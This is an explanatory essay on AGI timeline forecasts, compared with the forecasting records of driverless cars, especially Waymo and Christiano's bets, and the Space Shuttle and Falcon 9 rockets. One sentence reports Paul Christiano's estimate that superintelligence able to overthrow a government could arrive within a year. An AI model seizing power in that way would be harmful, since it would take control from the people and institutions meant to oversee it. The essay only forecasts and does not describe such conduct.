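# Skepticism about AGI timelines compared with forecasts for driverless cars, reusable rockets and other engineering projects

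## What is being forecast, and what consistent doubt would mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. People who study the field have made forecasts of when it will be built, known as timelines, that range from 2027 to the second half of the century. One common argument for the later dates is that big technical projects in general run late because of problems nobody foresaw, and AGI is a very big technical project.

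Consistent doubt about engineering forecasts means making the same allowance for the same kind of evidence. Arguments about AGI timelines often end in a dispute over whether the doubter is being fair. One person says AGI must be ten years off because large projects always hit surprises. Another replies that the same person expected Starship, SpaceX's giant reusable rocket, to work and didn't mention surprises then. The reply has some force, but less than it first seems to, because a consistent doubter can still expect different dates and delays for AGI and Starship.

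A rocket engineer can list the parts, fire each engine on a test stand, and know from physics that the finished vehicle is possible. Under the rule, a skeptic who thinks nobody can write such a list for AGI should add more time to AGI forecasts. The skeptic breaks the rule by adding ten years to one project and none to another when the evidence for both is equally good, perhaps because one sounds outlandish. Believers can also break it, for example by doubling every timeline a rocket company announces but taking an AI company's timelines at face value, without explaining the difference.

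*AI Timelines*, a written dialogue that Habryka published in 2023, contains a real version of this dispute. Ege Erdil, then at the research group Epoch AI, expected many unforeseen problems on the way to AGI. Erdil thought that Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, had made very little allowance for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even after you allow for Hofstadter's law. Kokotajlo answered that the law shouldn't be applied when extending a trend, just as nobody halves the slope of Moore's law, the long steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, from today onwards to be safe.

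Kokotajlo answers that the forecasts rest on different kinds of evidence. A step-by-step forecast lists the remaining tasks and adds up their durations, so every forgotten task makes the project finish later than predicted. A trend forecast extends a measured rate of progress, which already reflects past surprises. The two probably do deserve different allowances for delay. But a trend forecast of AGI also requires someone to decide how far along the curve AGI lies, and nobody has measured that. Erdil's doubt was largely about this step. He gave a 50% chance that models built on the growth of computing power would turn out to have captured most of what mattered, and saw no other clear path to AGI if they hadn't. Kokotajlo conceded that he had been wrong to expect AI companies to take the fastest route with gusto. He blamed this error partly on the planning fallacy and thought correcting it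 added a few years to his timeline.

The planning fallacy and unknown unknowns are different, though easy to confuse. The planning fallacy is forecasters' tendency to underestimate how long a project will take when they imagine its steps, even if they have listed every step. Unknown unknowns are whatever is missing from the list, and they can help a project as well as hinder it.

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, were a helpful surprise in late 2025. In October, the programmer Andrej Karpathy said they would need another decade to work properly, but he reversed that view two months later, as Wiblin (2026) recounts in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* Wiblin could see no progress on any of the supposed blockers during those two months. The same review gives four reasons why AGI might still take until the mid-2030s, among them that a shortage of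 computing power could hold back even fully automated research. A forecaster can put odds on each of the four, but needs an allowance for unknown unknowns to cover anything else.

### Reading a timeline

A timeline is most useful when it gives a probability for each date, such as 10% by 2028, 50% by 2035 and 80% by 2060. The median, here 2035, is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. It can differ from the most likely single year. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed scenario of the arrival of superhuman AI in *AI 2027*, and many readers took the title as a prediction of the date. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The median falls after the most likely year because the possible arrival dates have a long tail into the future but can't extend into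 the past.

A single miss also doesn't refute a forecast stated as a probability. Someone who said in 2018 that an event had a 60% chance of happening by 2023 also gave a 40% chance that it wouldn't. The miss is still evidence against the forecaster, and its strength can be calculated. If a rival gave the event only a 20% chance, the rival thought a miss 80% likely and the first forecaster thought it 40% likely, so the miss favors the rival two to one. Five misses in a row at 60% each would be much stronger evidence, since the chance of that is 0.4 to the fifth power, or about 1%, if the five projects are unrelated. Five forecasts about the same car company would tend to fail together, so those misses would be weaker evidence.

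The delay ratio measures how late a finished project was. It is the time the project took divided by the time forecast, both counted from the day of the forecast. For example, if an executive said in January 2016 that a flying taxi would carry passengers by January 2020, and it first did so in January 2026, the delay ratio would be ten years divided by four, or 2.5. A project is late if its ratio is above 1 and early if it is below 1. If the forecaster gave probabilities instead of a single date, the calculation uses the median date.

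For an unfinished project, the ratio is only a minimum, and it rises every year. Short forecasts can also make the ratio vary widely. If the executive had said "next year" every January, forecasts for the same taxi would range from a ratio of 10 in 2016 to a perfect 1 in 2025.

### Three meanings of AGI

In the 2023 dialogue, Habryka asked when AI systems would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away (roughly 2027), and Erdil's was 40 (roughly 2063). Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave a median of 13 years (roughly 2036). The question is about ability, so employers need not have replaced anyone. It leaves out physical work but covers nearly every profession that people practice from a desk at home, including ones that take years to learn.

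Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, defines two kinds of AGI. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, up to inventing scientific theories and composing symphonies. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg thought the minimal kind could be about two years away and expected the full kind three to six years after it. A headline writer could call either date Legg's forecast for AGI.

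Demis Hassabis, who also co-founded the company, reserves the term for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, describes Hassabis's proposed "Einstein Test", which checks whether a system trained only on what people knew up to 1911 can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Nearly every remote worker would fail this test, so a system could meet the remote-jobs standard and still fall short of AGI as Hassabis means it.

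These differences matter more because AI improves faster at some tasks than at others. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem, a famous puzzle in geometry. Wiblin compares this with a café in Stockholm that an AI system was managing at about the same time. The system had hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but it had also ordered 120 eggs that the café had no way to cook. Within two months the café's bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000. Someone who defines AGI by intellectual feats will think it is closer than someone who defines it by ordinary jobs.

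The wording of a question can move the forecast date by decades. In a large 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, but a 50% chance that all occupations would become fully automatable by 2116. An occupation is presumably made of tasks, so it is hard to see how both answers could be right.

### Forecasts in late 2026

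The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Kokotajlo now works. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they now think AI will probably surpass teams of the best human AI researchers during 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given that only even odds of happening before 2029.

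The main cause was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI itself. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

Erdil's dates have moved further, though from a much later start. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought Erdil and Kokotajlo back together in November. Erdil's median for full automation was now 2040, whereas in 2023 Erdil's median for automating just remote jobs had been about 2063. Erdil put the chance of a runaway loop of AI improving AI within three years at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, takes friction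 seriously but still thinks a very early date quite possible. Cotra remarked in 2023 that Christiano put more weight than either she or Kokotajlo did on things being hard and annoying and taking a long time. Yet in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview from November, Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government would arrive within a year if nobody slows down.

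Forecasters on Metaculus, a public platform, estimate when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system, and Longterm Wiki keeps a dated copy of their estimates. The newest expert survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records at predicting world events.

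| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, barring a deliberate slowdown |
| Shane Legg (The Decoder) | December 2025 | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis (Kanchwala) | October 2026 | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years, so about 2028 or 2029 |
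| Metaculus (Longterm Wiki) | March 2026 | First general AI system announced | September 2032 |
| Ege Erdil (Patel) | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | Median 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

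Legg and Hassabis probably disagree, although their forecasts look close in this table. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so if minimal AGI arrives in 2028, full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034. Hassabis expects something similar sooner than that.

The experts' date of 2050 assumes that the event happens before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Without that assumption, the chance by 2050 is half of 80%, or about 40%, and it reaches 50% around 2057. These figures are rough because the medians of separate answers don't multiply exactly. The experts were also forecasting a demanding event. The system must be on sale, cost no more than five times the equivalent human labor, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The survey closed in May, six months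 before the news that led Lifland and colleagues to change their forecasts.

Forecasts also depend on who is asked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes one group, many of them junior AI professionals, in which half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. The researchers in the 2023 survey gave even odds of much the same event happening by 2047.

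### Choosing past projects to compare

A test of whether people apply doubt evenly needs past projects with dates forecast in advance and outcomes an outsider can check, such as a paying passenger riding in a car with nobody at the wheel. It should include projects that beat their forecasts as well as ones that ran late, because late projects alone would make every skeptic look right. Driverless cars, reusable rockets and fusion power are known for missing their dates, while solar power and Covid-19 vaccines are known for beating expectations. AI milestones also belong in the comparison. By Todd's (2026) count in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, most of the recent forecasts of those milestones were too slow.

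The fraction of these projects that ran late is not a reliable base rate for AGI. A base rate should come from a complete or random sample of a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to predict the present one, and famous projects are neither complete nor random. People remember projects that finished very late or very early. A bridge that opens on time makes no news, and a project that a company quietly drops has no completion date to check. If someone picks cases to show errors in both directions, their selection also determines the fraction that ran late.

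In any case, there are too few projects to estimate precisely how often they run late. If six projects were a fair random draw and four ran late, the true share of late projects could be anywhere from about 30% to 90%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

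## Driverless cars

A driverless car steers, brakes and navigates with no person ready to take over. Engineers grade automation by level. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions, but a person must take over when alerted. A Level 4 car needs no one ready to take over as long as it stays within set limits, usually a mapped part of a city. A Level 5 car could drive itself wherever and whenever a human could drive. The robotaxis now on American streets are Level 4. Most belong to Waymo, which began in 2009 as a secret project inside Google and is now a separate company under Google's parent, Alphabet.

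Skeptics about AGI often cite these cars as a warning, so it matters how late they really were.

### What people forecast

Company executives made most of the well-known forecasts. In *AGI Has Been Delayed*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes several from Elon Musk of Tesla and from Chris Urmson, who led Google's project and later ran a rival, Aurora. In 2021 Gizmodo reviewed other companies' promises. The table also includes an early forecast by Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and one from a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues.

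| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google | 2012 | Ordinary people can experience driverless cars within five years | Happened in 2020, in Phoenix |
| Chris Urmson, Google | 2015 | Driverless cars are so plentiful by 2020 that his son needs no license (a hope) | Missed |
| Wang Jin, Baidu | 2015 | Baidu sells driverless cars to Chinese consumers by 2020 | Missed |
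| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2015 | Teslas have "complete autonomy" by 2017, and regulators approve it a year later | Missed |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017 | Missed |
| John Zimmer, Lyft | 2016 | Most Lyft rides are in fully autonomous cars within five years | Missed |
| Ford | 2016 | Ford has robotaxis without steering wheels in service by 2021 | Missed |
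| AI researchers (survey) | 2016 | Machines drive trucks better than people by 2027 (median) | Date not yet reached |
| Honda | 2017 | Honda has a Level 3 car on the market by 2020 | Happened in March 2021 |
| McKinsey | 2017 | Level 4 vehicles probably appear within five years, in limited areas | Happened in 2020 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2017 | People can safely sleep in their Teslas in about two years | Missed |
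| Chris Urmson, Aurora | 2018 | Tens of thousands of driverless vehicles are on the road in 2020 or 2021 (a target) | Missed |

Brin's delay ratio is about 1.6, since the event he predicted took eight years instead of five. Honda's is about 1.1, the lowest of any carmaker here, but Honda had promised much less. It leased only 100 of the cars, and they drove themselves only in slow highway traffic. Zimmer's ratio is already at least 2 and still rising.

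For four years, Musk kept predicting that driverless cars were one or two years away. In 2019 he said that a million Teslas would be able to drive without anyone paying attention in 2020. Brooks correctly predicted that there would be no true Tesla robotaxis at the end of 2020. Musk's failed predictions all concern the same event, so together they are little more evidence than one failed prediction.

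None of the executives gave a probability, and several were stating hopes or targets. Urmson's 2018 figure, for example, was the schedule Aurora's partners wanted. The executives also had cars to sell or investors to attract. McKinsey had less at stake, and its forecast was more accurate. It expected the cars to operate only in limited areas at first, and warned that testing might take years because the systems had to encounter many uncommon situations.

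By 2019 Urmson was saying that driverless cars would spread onto the roads "over the next 30 to 50 years", a forecast that made him a favorite of the skeptics. Brooks took this as a date for Level 5 and as a sign that the industry had finally become realistic. One of Brooks's readers replied with a fuller quotation, in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years and a gradual spread over the 30 to 50 years after that. The small deployments came on time. But in another interview that year, Urmson expected tens of thousands of vehicles within five years, and even in November 2026 Waymo had fewer than 5,000.

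### Christiano's bets

Paul Christiano's forecast is easier to score because it had a number, a date and a countable event. In early 2016 he began to bet, at even odds, that the public would be able to hail driverless cars in ten US cities by July 2023, which he thought was 60% likely. Nearly everyone he talked to thought 50% was too high, and the three people he asked who worked on driverless cars thought that figure was crazy. He made about a dozen of these bets. His estimate was 50–60% by mid-2017 and below 50% by 2018. He lost the bets in July 2023, when Phoenix was the only city with a strong claim to count.

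Engineers were much more cautious in private than executives were in public. Christiano concluded that the supposed wild optimism of the 2010s had mostly consisted of vague headlines, high company valuations and Musk. A high valuation doesn't require much optimism, because an investor who thinks a business has a 10% chance of being worth $500 billion can reasonably value it at up to $50 billion today while expecting it to fail.

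He also thought his 60% had been a mistake and that 30–40% would have been sensible given what he knew. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours on the subject. Ten cities is a lot, and he decided he should have given more weight to the experts, who may know of obstacles they can't easily explain. But he thought 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%.

Some arithmetic supports him on that last point. All dozen bets concerned the same event, so they count as one miss. Someone who had said 10% gave that miss a 90% chance, and Christiano gave it 40%, so the miss favors the skeptic by a little over two to one. But what happened after the deadline is also evidence, and by October 2026 the ten-city mark had been reached. If each forecaster thought the event equally likely in every year in which it hadn't yet happened, Christiano's 60% implies about a 13% chance that it would fall between July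 2023 and October 2026, and the skeptic's 10% implies about 4%. On the full record, Christiano comes out ahead by roughly three to one. The assumption is crude, since nobody expected ten cities in 2017, and a skeptic who had expected a surge just after 2023 would do better.

Waymo reached ten metropolitan areas on 24 February 2026 if invitation-only service counts. That day it took its first public riders in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, all by invitation, according to its *Ready to Ride* (2026). In 2023 some readers of Christiano's account had already objected to counting San Francisco because riders there had to get through a waiting list. By that standard, the tenth city came later. Waymo opened Miami and Orlando to everyone in April (*Florida's New Way to Ride*, 2026), Dallas on 4 August (*From the road*, 2026), Houston on 20 August, and San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa on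 14 October.

| Market | Open to everyone | Among the 50 largest US cities |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta | Before 2026 | Yes, all five |
| Miami | April 2026 | Yes |
| Orlando | April 2026 | No |
| Dallas | 4 August 2026 | Yes |
| Houston | 20 August 2026 | Yes |
| San Antonio | 14 October 2026 | Yes |
| San Diego | 14 October 2026 | Yes |

The last column matters for a second forecast, which Christiano made in July 2023 when a reader asked him for a new estimate. His median was 2.5 years until driverless cars served the public in ten of the fifty largest US cities. Orlando is too small to qualify by the population inside its city limits, but its metropolitan area is easily big enough. Without Orlando, the tenth city was San Diego. Counting San Jose separately from San Francisco, or Mesa separately from Phoenix, would make the date of the tenth city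 somewhat earlier.

Christiano's 2016 forecast allowed a little over seven years, and it took about ten. The delay ratio is therefore about 1.4, whether the tenth city arrived in February or October. This slightly understates the delay, because July 2023 was his 60% date and his median must have been earlier. If the median was mid-2022, the ratio is 1.6 or 1.7.

Christiano's 2023 forecast pointed to January 2026. The milestone came one month late if invitations count and less than nine months late if they don't, for a ratio between 1.0 and 1.3. That is a good result for someone who said he knew nothing about the field beyond public announcements and who changed his answer by half a year within a minute of posting it. The question was also easier than in 2016, when no company had a working service. By 2023 Waymo had one in Phoenix, and Christiano only had to guess how fast the company could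 repeat it. His other 2023 estimate, of 3.5 years for service covering more than half of the commutes in each city, runs to January 2027.

### Why a good demonstration was far from a product

Andrej Karpathy, who led AI work on Tesla's driving software from 2017 to 2022, had a flawless ride around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars in about 2014. He thought the technology was close. In a 2025 interview, he explained the slow progress since then in terms of "nines" of reliability. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99% of the time has two. Each extra nine removes nine-tenths of the remaining failures, and in his experience each takes about as much work as the last.

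A passenger learns almost nothing about a driverless car's reliability from one short, flawless ride. Suppose one car makes a serious error every 100 miles on average, and another every 10 million. The first would complete a ten-mile demonstration without a serious error about 90% of the time, and the second almost always would.

American drivers kill someone about once every 80 million miles. A car that would cause a fatal crash every 100 miles without a human supervisor therefore needs almost six more nines of reliability to match them, where each nine is a tenfold drop in the failure rate. Karpathy thought that Tesla had gained two or three nines in about five years, and six nines at that pace would take 10 to 15 years. This is only an illustration, because most errors kill nobody and different kinds of error improve at different rates, but it shows how a car could seem nearly finished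 in 2014 and need another decade. Brooks repeats a 2019 report that Uber was still far from its goal of having safety drivers intervene only once every 13 miles.

Proving that driverless cars are reliable also takes many miles of driving. To show with 95% confidence that its cars cause deaths no more often than human drivers do, a company must drive about 240 million miles without causing a death. According to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), Waymo now covers about 50 million driverless miles a quarter, so the test would take more than a year at its present size, and a startup with a hundred test cars could not realistically finish it.

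This is one reason Waymo doubts that a driver-assistance system can grow gradually into a driverless one. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, reports that Waymo calls this route a "false summit", a criticism aimed at Tesla without naming it. A person watching the road supplies the last few nines of reliability, so a car can be a popular product for years without anyone knowing how it would do alone. Tesla would answer that its customers' cars collect far more driving data than any robotaxi fleet. The disagreement is partly about whether more data from supervised driving can supply those last nines.

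After losing his bets, Christiano similarly concluded that the gap between pretty good and good enough is much bigger than it looks from outside. He thought driving was an unusually hard case because most of it is easy, and a good driver is mainly someone who doesn't make a mistake in the rare dangerous moments. The driver also has to act at once, with no chance to check the work.

Waymo is still finding errors in how its cars drive near construction sites and school buses. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, describes a June recall after cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. Other Waymo cars passed stopped school buses whose red lights were flashing. Waymo said it had finished installing a software fix by 17 November 2025, but The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that most of the incidents reported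 to the US road-safety regulator happened after that date. In November 2026 the regulator began investigating whether the fix had worked.

Engineers knew that driverless cars would have to handle school buses, roadworks and police officers waving traffic through, but they underestimated how long this would take. That is an example of the planning fallacy, not of unknown unknowns. The Covid-19 pandemic, which Christiano thought had set ride-hailing back badly, is a better example of an unknown unknown. Most of the delay seems to have come from problems that people had foreseen, so the history of driverless cars is weaker evidence than it first appears for the claim that big projects run late because of problems nobody foresaw.

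An accident can also set a company back far more than the damage it causes would suggest. In July 2023 Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary and then Waymo's main American rival, was running driverless cars in several cities and announcing more. That October, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the next year. Anyone forecasting in summer 2023 how many cities would have driverless cars should have allowed for the chance that one accident would remove a whole company.

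Even a safe driverless car can't start work in a new city without preparation. Waymo first maps the streets, then tests with a person at the wheel. AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) describes the company as about to start both steps in its first German city. In July 2026, *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities* (Holt, 2026) reported that Waymo was about to remove its human supervisors in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. By early September it was admitting riders from its waiting lists in three of those cities, and by mid-October, about three months after the supervisors were removed, anyone could ride in San Diego and Tampa. By comparison, Waymo's second city, San Francisco, came four years after Phoenix.

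The pace of further expansion depends in large part on regulators. California's utilities commission approved a large expansion of driverless cars in August 2026, but three months later the state's motor vehicle department barred them from freeways.

Driverless cars need fewer nines of reliability to operate if people can help them remotely. When a Waymo's software can't handle a situation, the car can stop and get advice from a person in an office. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 161,824 such stops in California between July and September, about one for every 200 miles. The cars are still many nines short of never needing a person. They can run as a taxi service because the software detects most of the situations it can't handle, and the car waits briefly for help instead of risking a crash. The rate of stops per mile was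 the same as in the previous quarter, so the company needs more helpers as its cars drive more miles.

### Waymo and its rivals in December 2026

Waymo operates in about 15 metropolitan areas. Counts vary because the company opens cities in stages. Compton counted 14 in September (*Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026), and Potter counted 15 in November (*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo is also expanding within existing areas. In one week in October, it added coverage in places from Nashville to the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

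Waymo's fleet has 4,488 cars. In February, Associated Press' *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* (2026) reported more than 400,000 trips a week, and Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said the service was on track to pass one million by the end of the year. By mid-November it was providing a little over half a million a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo would have to roughly double its rides in six weeks to reach the goal, after growing by about a quarter in nine months. It will almost certainly miss, even though it is the most successful company in the field and was forecasting less than a year ahead about a service it already runs.

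Hubbard's figures for California may show some of the reasons. September was Waymo's busiest month there, with about 357,000 rides a week. That was about 50% more than a year earlier, but only 8% more than the peak in April. Rides fell in July and August, around the time of a freeway shutdown, and from July to September the cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand. If so, improving the driving won't be enough for Waymo to reach a million rides a week.

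The crash record is much stronger. Waymo compares its crashes per driverless mile with the rate for human drivers in the places where it operates, which it calculates from police reports and estimates of how far people drive. It counts every crash involving one of its cars, whoever is to blame. Through June 2026 its cars had driven more than 270 million miles and had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. In February the company reported a tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries, based on 127 million miles.

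Waymo does this analysis itself and has to estimate the human injury rate. It raises that rate to allow for injuries that people never report to the police, which makes the comparison somewhat more favorable to its cars, but not by nearly enough to explain an 82% gap. The choice of which crashes to count makes a bigger difference. California's regulator recorded 201 Waymo collisions between July and September, or 6 per million miles, the lowest rate in seven quarters. American drivers have about two police-reported crashes per million miles, but the two rates aren't comparable, because California counts any contact, however slight, and most human drivers don't call the police about a scraped bumper.

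Waymo has had trouble on freeways. It halted freeway trips for more than two months and resumed them at the end of July. Between 1 October and 6 November its cars had eight incidents in closed lanes, and on 9 November they had three more, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One car also drove onto the shoulder to get past police who were holding back traffic. On 11 November California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company soon stopped driving on freeways everywhere. The Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin lost the service, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

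Nobody was hurt in the eleven closed-lane incidents. If the fleet was driving about 50 million miles a quarter, they happened about once every two million miles. At that rate, a typical American driver, who covers perhaps 13,000 miles a year, would have one about every 150 years. A fleet of this size has about two a week, and the error looks worse because every car runs the same software and can repeat it. Waymo then issued two recalls of all 4,488 cars on the same day, one over closed lanes and the other because cars didn't stay stopped when police signaled by hand. At the end of November, one of the recalls still had no fix.

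Waymo's American rivals are well behind. In February, the Associated Press described Tesla and Amazon's Zoox as still testing in a few US cities. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat, almost eight years after the date Musk first gave for complete autonomy. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go service reached 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. Baidu missed Wang Jin's date for selling driverless cars to consumers, but it built one of the largest robotaxi services in the world.

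### How "solved" and "failed" can both be right

Suppose someone said in January 2016, "We'll have driverless cars in five years." Many people made similar predictions. The delay ratio for that prediction depends on what the speaker meant.

| Milestone | When it happened | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The public can ride with nobody at the wheel in one US city | October 2020 | 0.95 |
| Waymo carries public riders in ten US metropolitan areas | February 2026 | 2.0 |
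| Anyone can hail a driverless car in ten of the 50 largest US cities | October 2026 | 2.2 |
| A car can drive anywhere a person can (Level 5) | Not by December 2026 | At least 2.2 |

Depending on how it is interpreted, the same forecast was slightly early, took twice as long as predicted to come true, or has yet to come true. People who think the problem is solved can point to half a million rides a week and a crash record better than that of most human drivers. Those who think the industry failed can point out that Waymos make up roughly one in 60,000 vehicles on American roads, can't currently use freeways, and stop for remote help every 200 miles.

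Critics and enthusiasts can both change the milestone after the fact. In 2019 Brooks set three conditions for a true robotaxi: no safety driver, ordinary streets, and paying members of the public who choose where to go. No service then met even the first. Waymo has since met all three, so a critic who now asks about snow or freeways is raising a fair but new question. Enthusiasts also change the milestone if they expected in 2015 that children wouldn't need driving licenses by 2020 and now measure progress by the number of cities with robotaxis.

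A forecast avoids most of this if it specifies a countable event before anyone knows the answer. Christiano's forecast did, but for almost eight months, from February to October 2026, honest people could still disagree about whether an invitation counts.

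## Reusable rockets

Most rockets fly only once. Their stages fall into the sea or burn up, so the next customer pays for new ones. A reusable rocket comes back and flies again, which makes launches cheaper only if repairing it costs less than building another. People who promised reusable rockets usually promised a price as well as a date, so their forecasts can fail because the rocket is late, doesn't work, or works but saves no money.

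### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle had a winged orbiter that carried the crew, two solid-fuel boosters that ships recovered from the ocean, and a large fuel tank that NASA threw away on every flight. In March 1972 NASA planned 581 flights by the end of 1990, or about 48 a year. A year later it raised that to 779 flights by 1991, or about 60 a year. Congress's auditors reviewed the estimates in GAO's *Analysis Of Cost Estimates For The Space Shuttle And Two Alternate Programs* (1973). The policy analyst Roger Pielke Jr. recalled in Michigan Public's *shuttle legacy grand though not what was planned* (2011) that NASA was then talking about a marginal cost of roughly $15 million for each extra flight.

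NASA's forecast for the Space Shuttle's first flight was more accurate than its forecast for the flight rate. NASA expected flights to begin in 1979, and the first came in April 1981, a delay ratio of about 1.3. By the end of 1990 it had flown fewer than 40 missions instead of the projected 581, and its best year was 1985, with nine. Pielke (2011), in *Space Shuttle Costs*, estimates that the program cost $192 billion through 2010, in 2010 dollars, or about $1.5 billion for each of the 131 flights in that period.

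The Shuttle's actual cost per flight was about 12 times the forecast in the 1972 plan. Comparing $1.5 billion with $15 million gives a factor of 100, but those figures are in different years' dollars, and only the larger one includes development and other fixed costs. Excluding satellites and other payloads, the plan budgeted about $16 billion to develop the Shuttle and fly it 581 times, or $28 million a flight. That is about $125 million in 2010 dollars. NASA spent 2.7 times what it had planned, over a much longer period, and got less than a quarter of the flights.

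Each Shuttle flight cost far more than promised mainly because most of the costs were fixed and the Shuttle flew less often than planned. *Space Shuttle Operations and Infrastructure* (McCleskey 2005), a NASA study of why the Shuttle took so long to prepare and cost so much, gives an average cost of about $500 million a flight but a marginal cost of only about $100 million. The promised $15 million would have been roughly $50 million in early-1990s dollars, so the marginal cost was about twice what NASA had promised. The rest of the average cost paid for people and buildings that NASA needed however often the Shuttle flew. If those fixed costs were $3 billion a year, a flight cost $475 million at eight flights a year and $850 million at four. At 48 a year, it would have cost about $160 million, if the same workforce could have managed that many.

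The plan allowed two weeks to prepare the Shuttle for its next launch, but the eight turnarounds McCleskey examined took between 84 and 223 days. They led to launches in 1997, during the program's busiest sustained period after the Challenger accident. The 84-day turnaround was for a second attempt at a mission that a faulty fuel cell had cut short, and the Shuttle carried the same main payload both times.

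Unplanned troubleshooting and repair took about 30% of the hours spent on the orbiter, the largest share. Much of that time went to the tiles that protected it from the heat of re-entry, and to finding and replacing faulty components. Routine servicing took another 21%, including waterproofing the tiles and cleaning compartments dirtied during other repairs. Because technicians had taken so much of the vehicle apart, engineers around the country had to confirm that it was fit to fly again. Planning, engineering and management took nearly half the budget. By the end, the program needed 35,000 people to maintain the vehicles, according to Physics Today's *Cheap access to space still a distant dream* (2011).

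People could see in 1972 that maintenance was a weak point in the plan, though nobody could have listed every repair. NASA expected to need fewer people to launch the Shuttle than it then needed for the Titan IIIC, a smaller rocket with no crew. It expected maintenance to take about as many people as the Air Force's C-5A cargo plane, which cost less than half as much to buy. GAO called these assumptions optimistic, and also doubted that NASA would lose no more than one orbiter in the first 1,000 flights, as it assumed. NASA lost two in 135, and each accident stopped flights for more than two years. As with driverless cars, people had identified most of the problems but underestimated them.

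Past experience would also have helped. McCleskey notes that most launch systems have fallen well short of their planned capacity, and that military studies first justified the Saturn rocket by citing a need for 100 launches a year. In 1992 Pielke and Radford Byerly used the Shuttle's first eight years of flights to forecast its next two decades. They expected eight flights a year at about $800 million each, but the Shuttle averaged 4.7 a year at about $1 billion each. Their forecast of the flight rate was too high by a factor of 1.7, compared with about ten for the 1972 plan.

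### Falcon 9

In September 2011, two months after the last Shuttle landed, Elon Musk announced that SpaceX would try to land the first stage, or booster, of its Falcon 9 rocket using its engines. SpaceX had already tried parachutes, but the boosters broke up as they fell back into the atmosphere. Under the new plan, the booster would separate a few minutes after launch, turn around, relight some of its engines and land on legs. The second stage would continue to orbit, and SpaceX would discard it.

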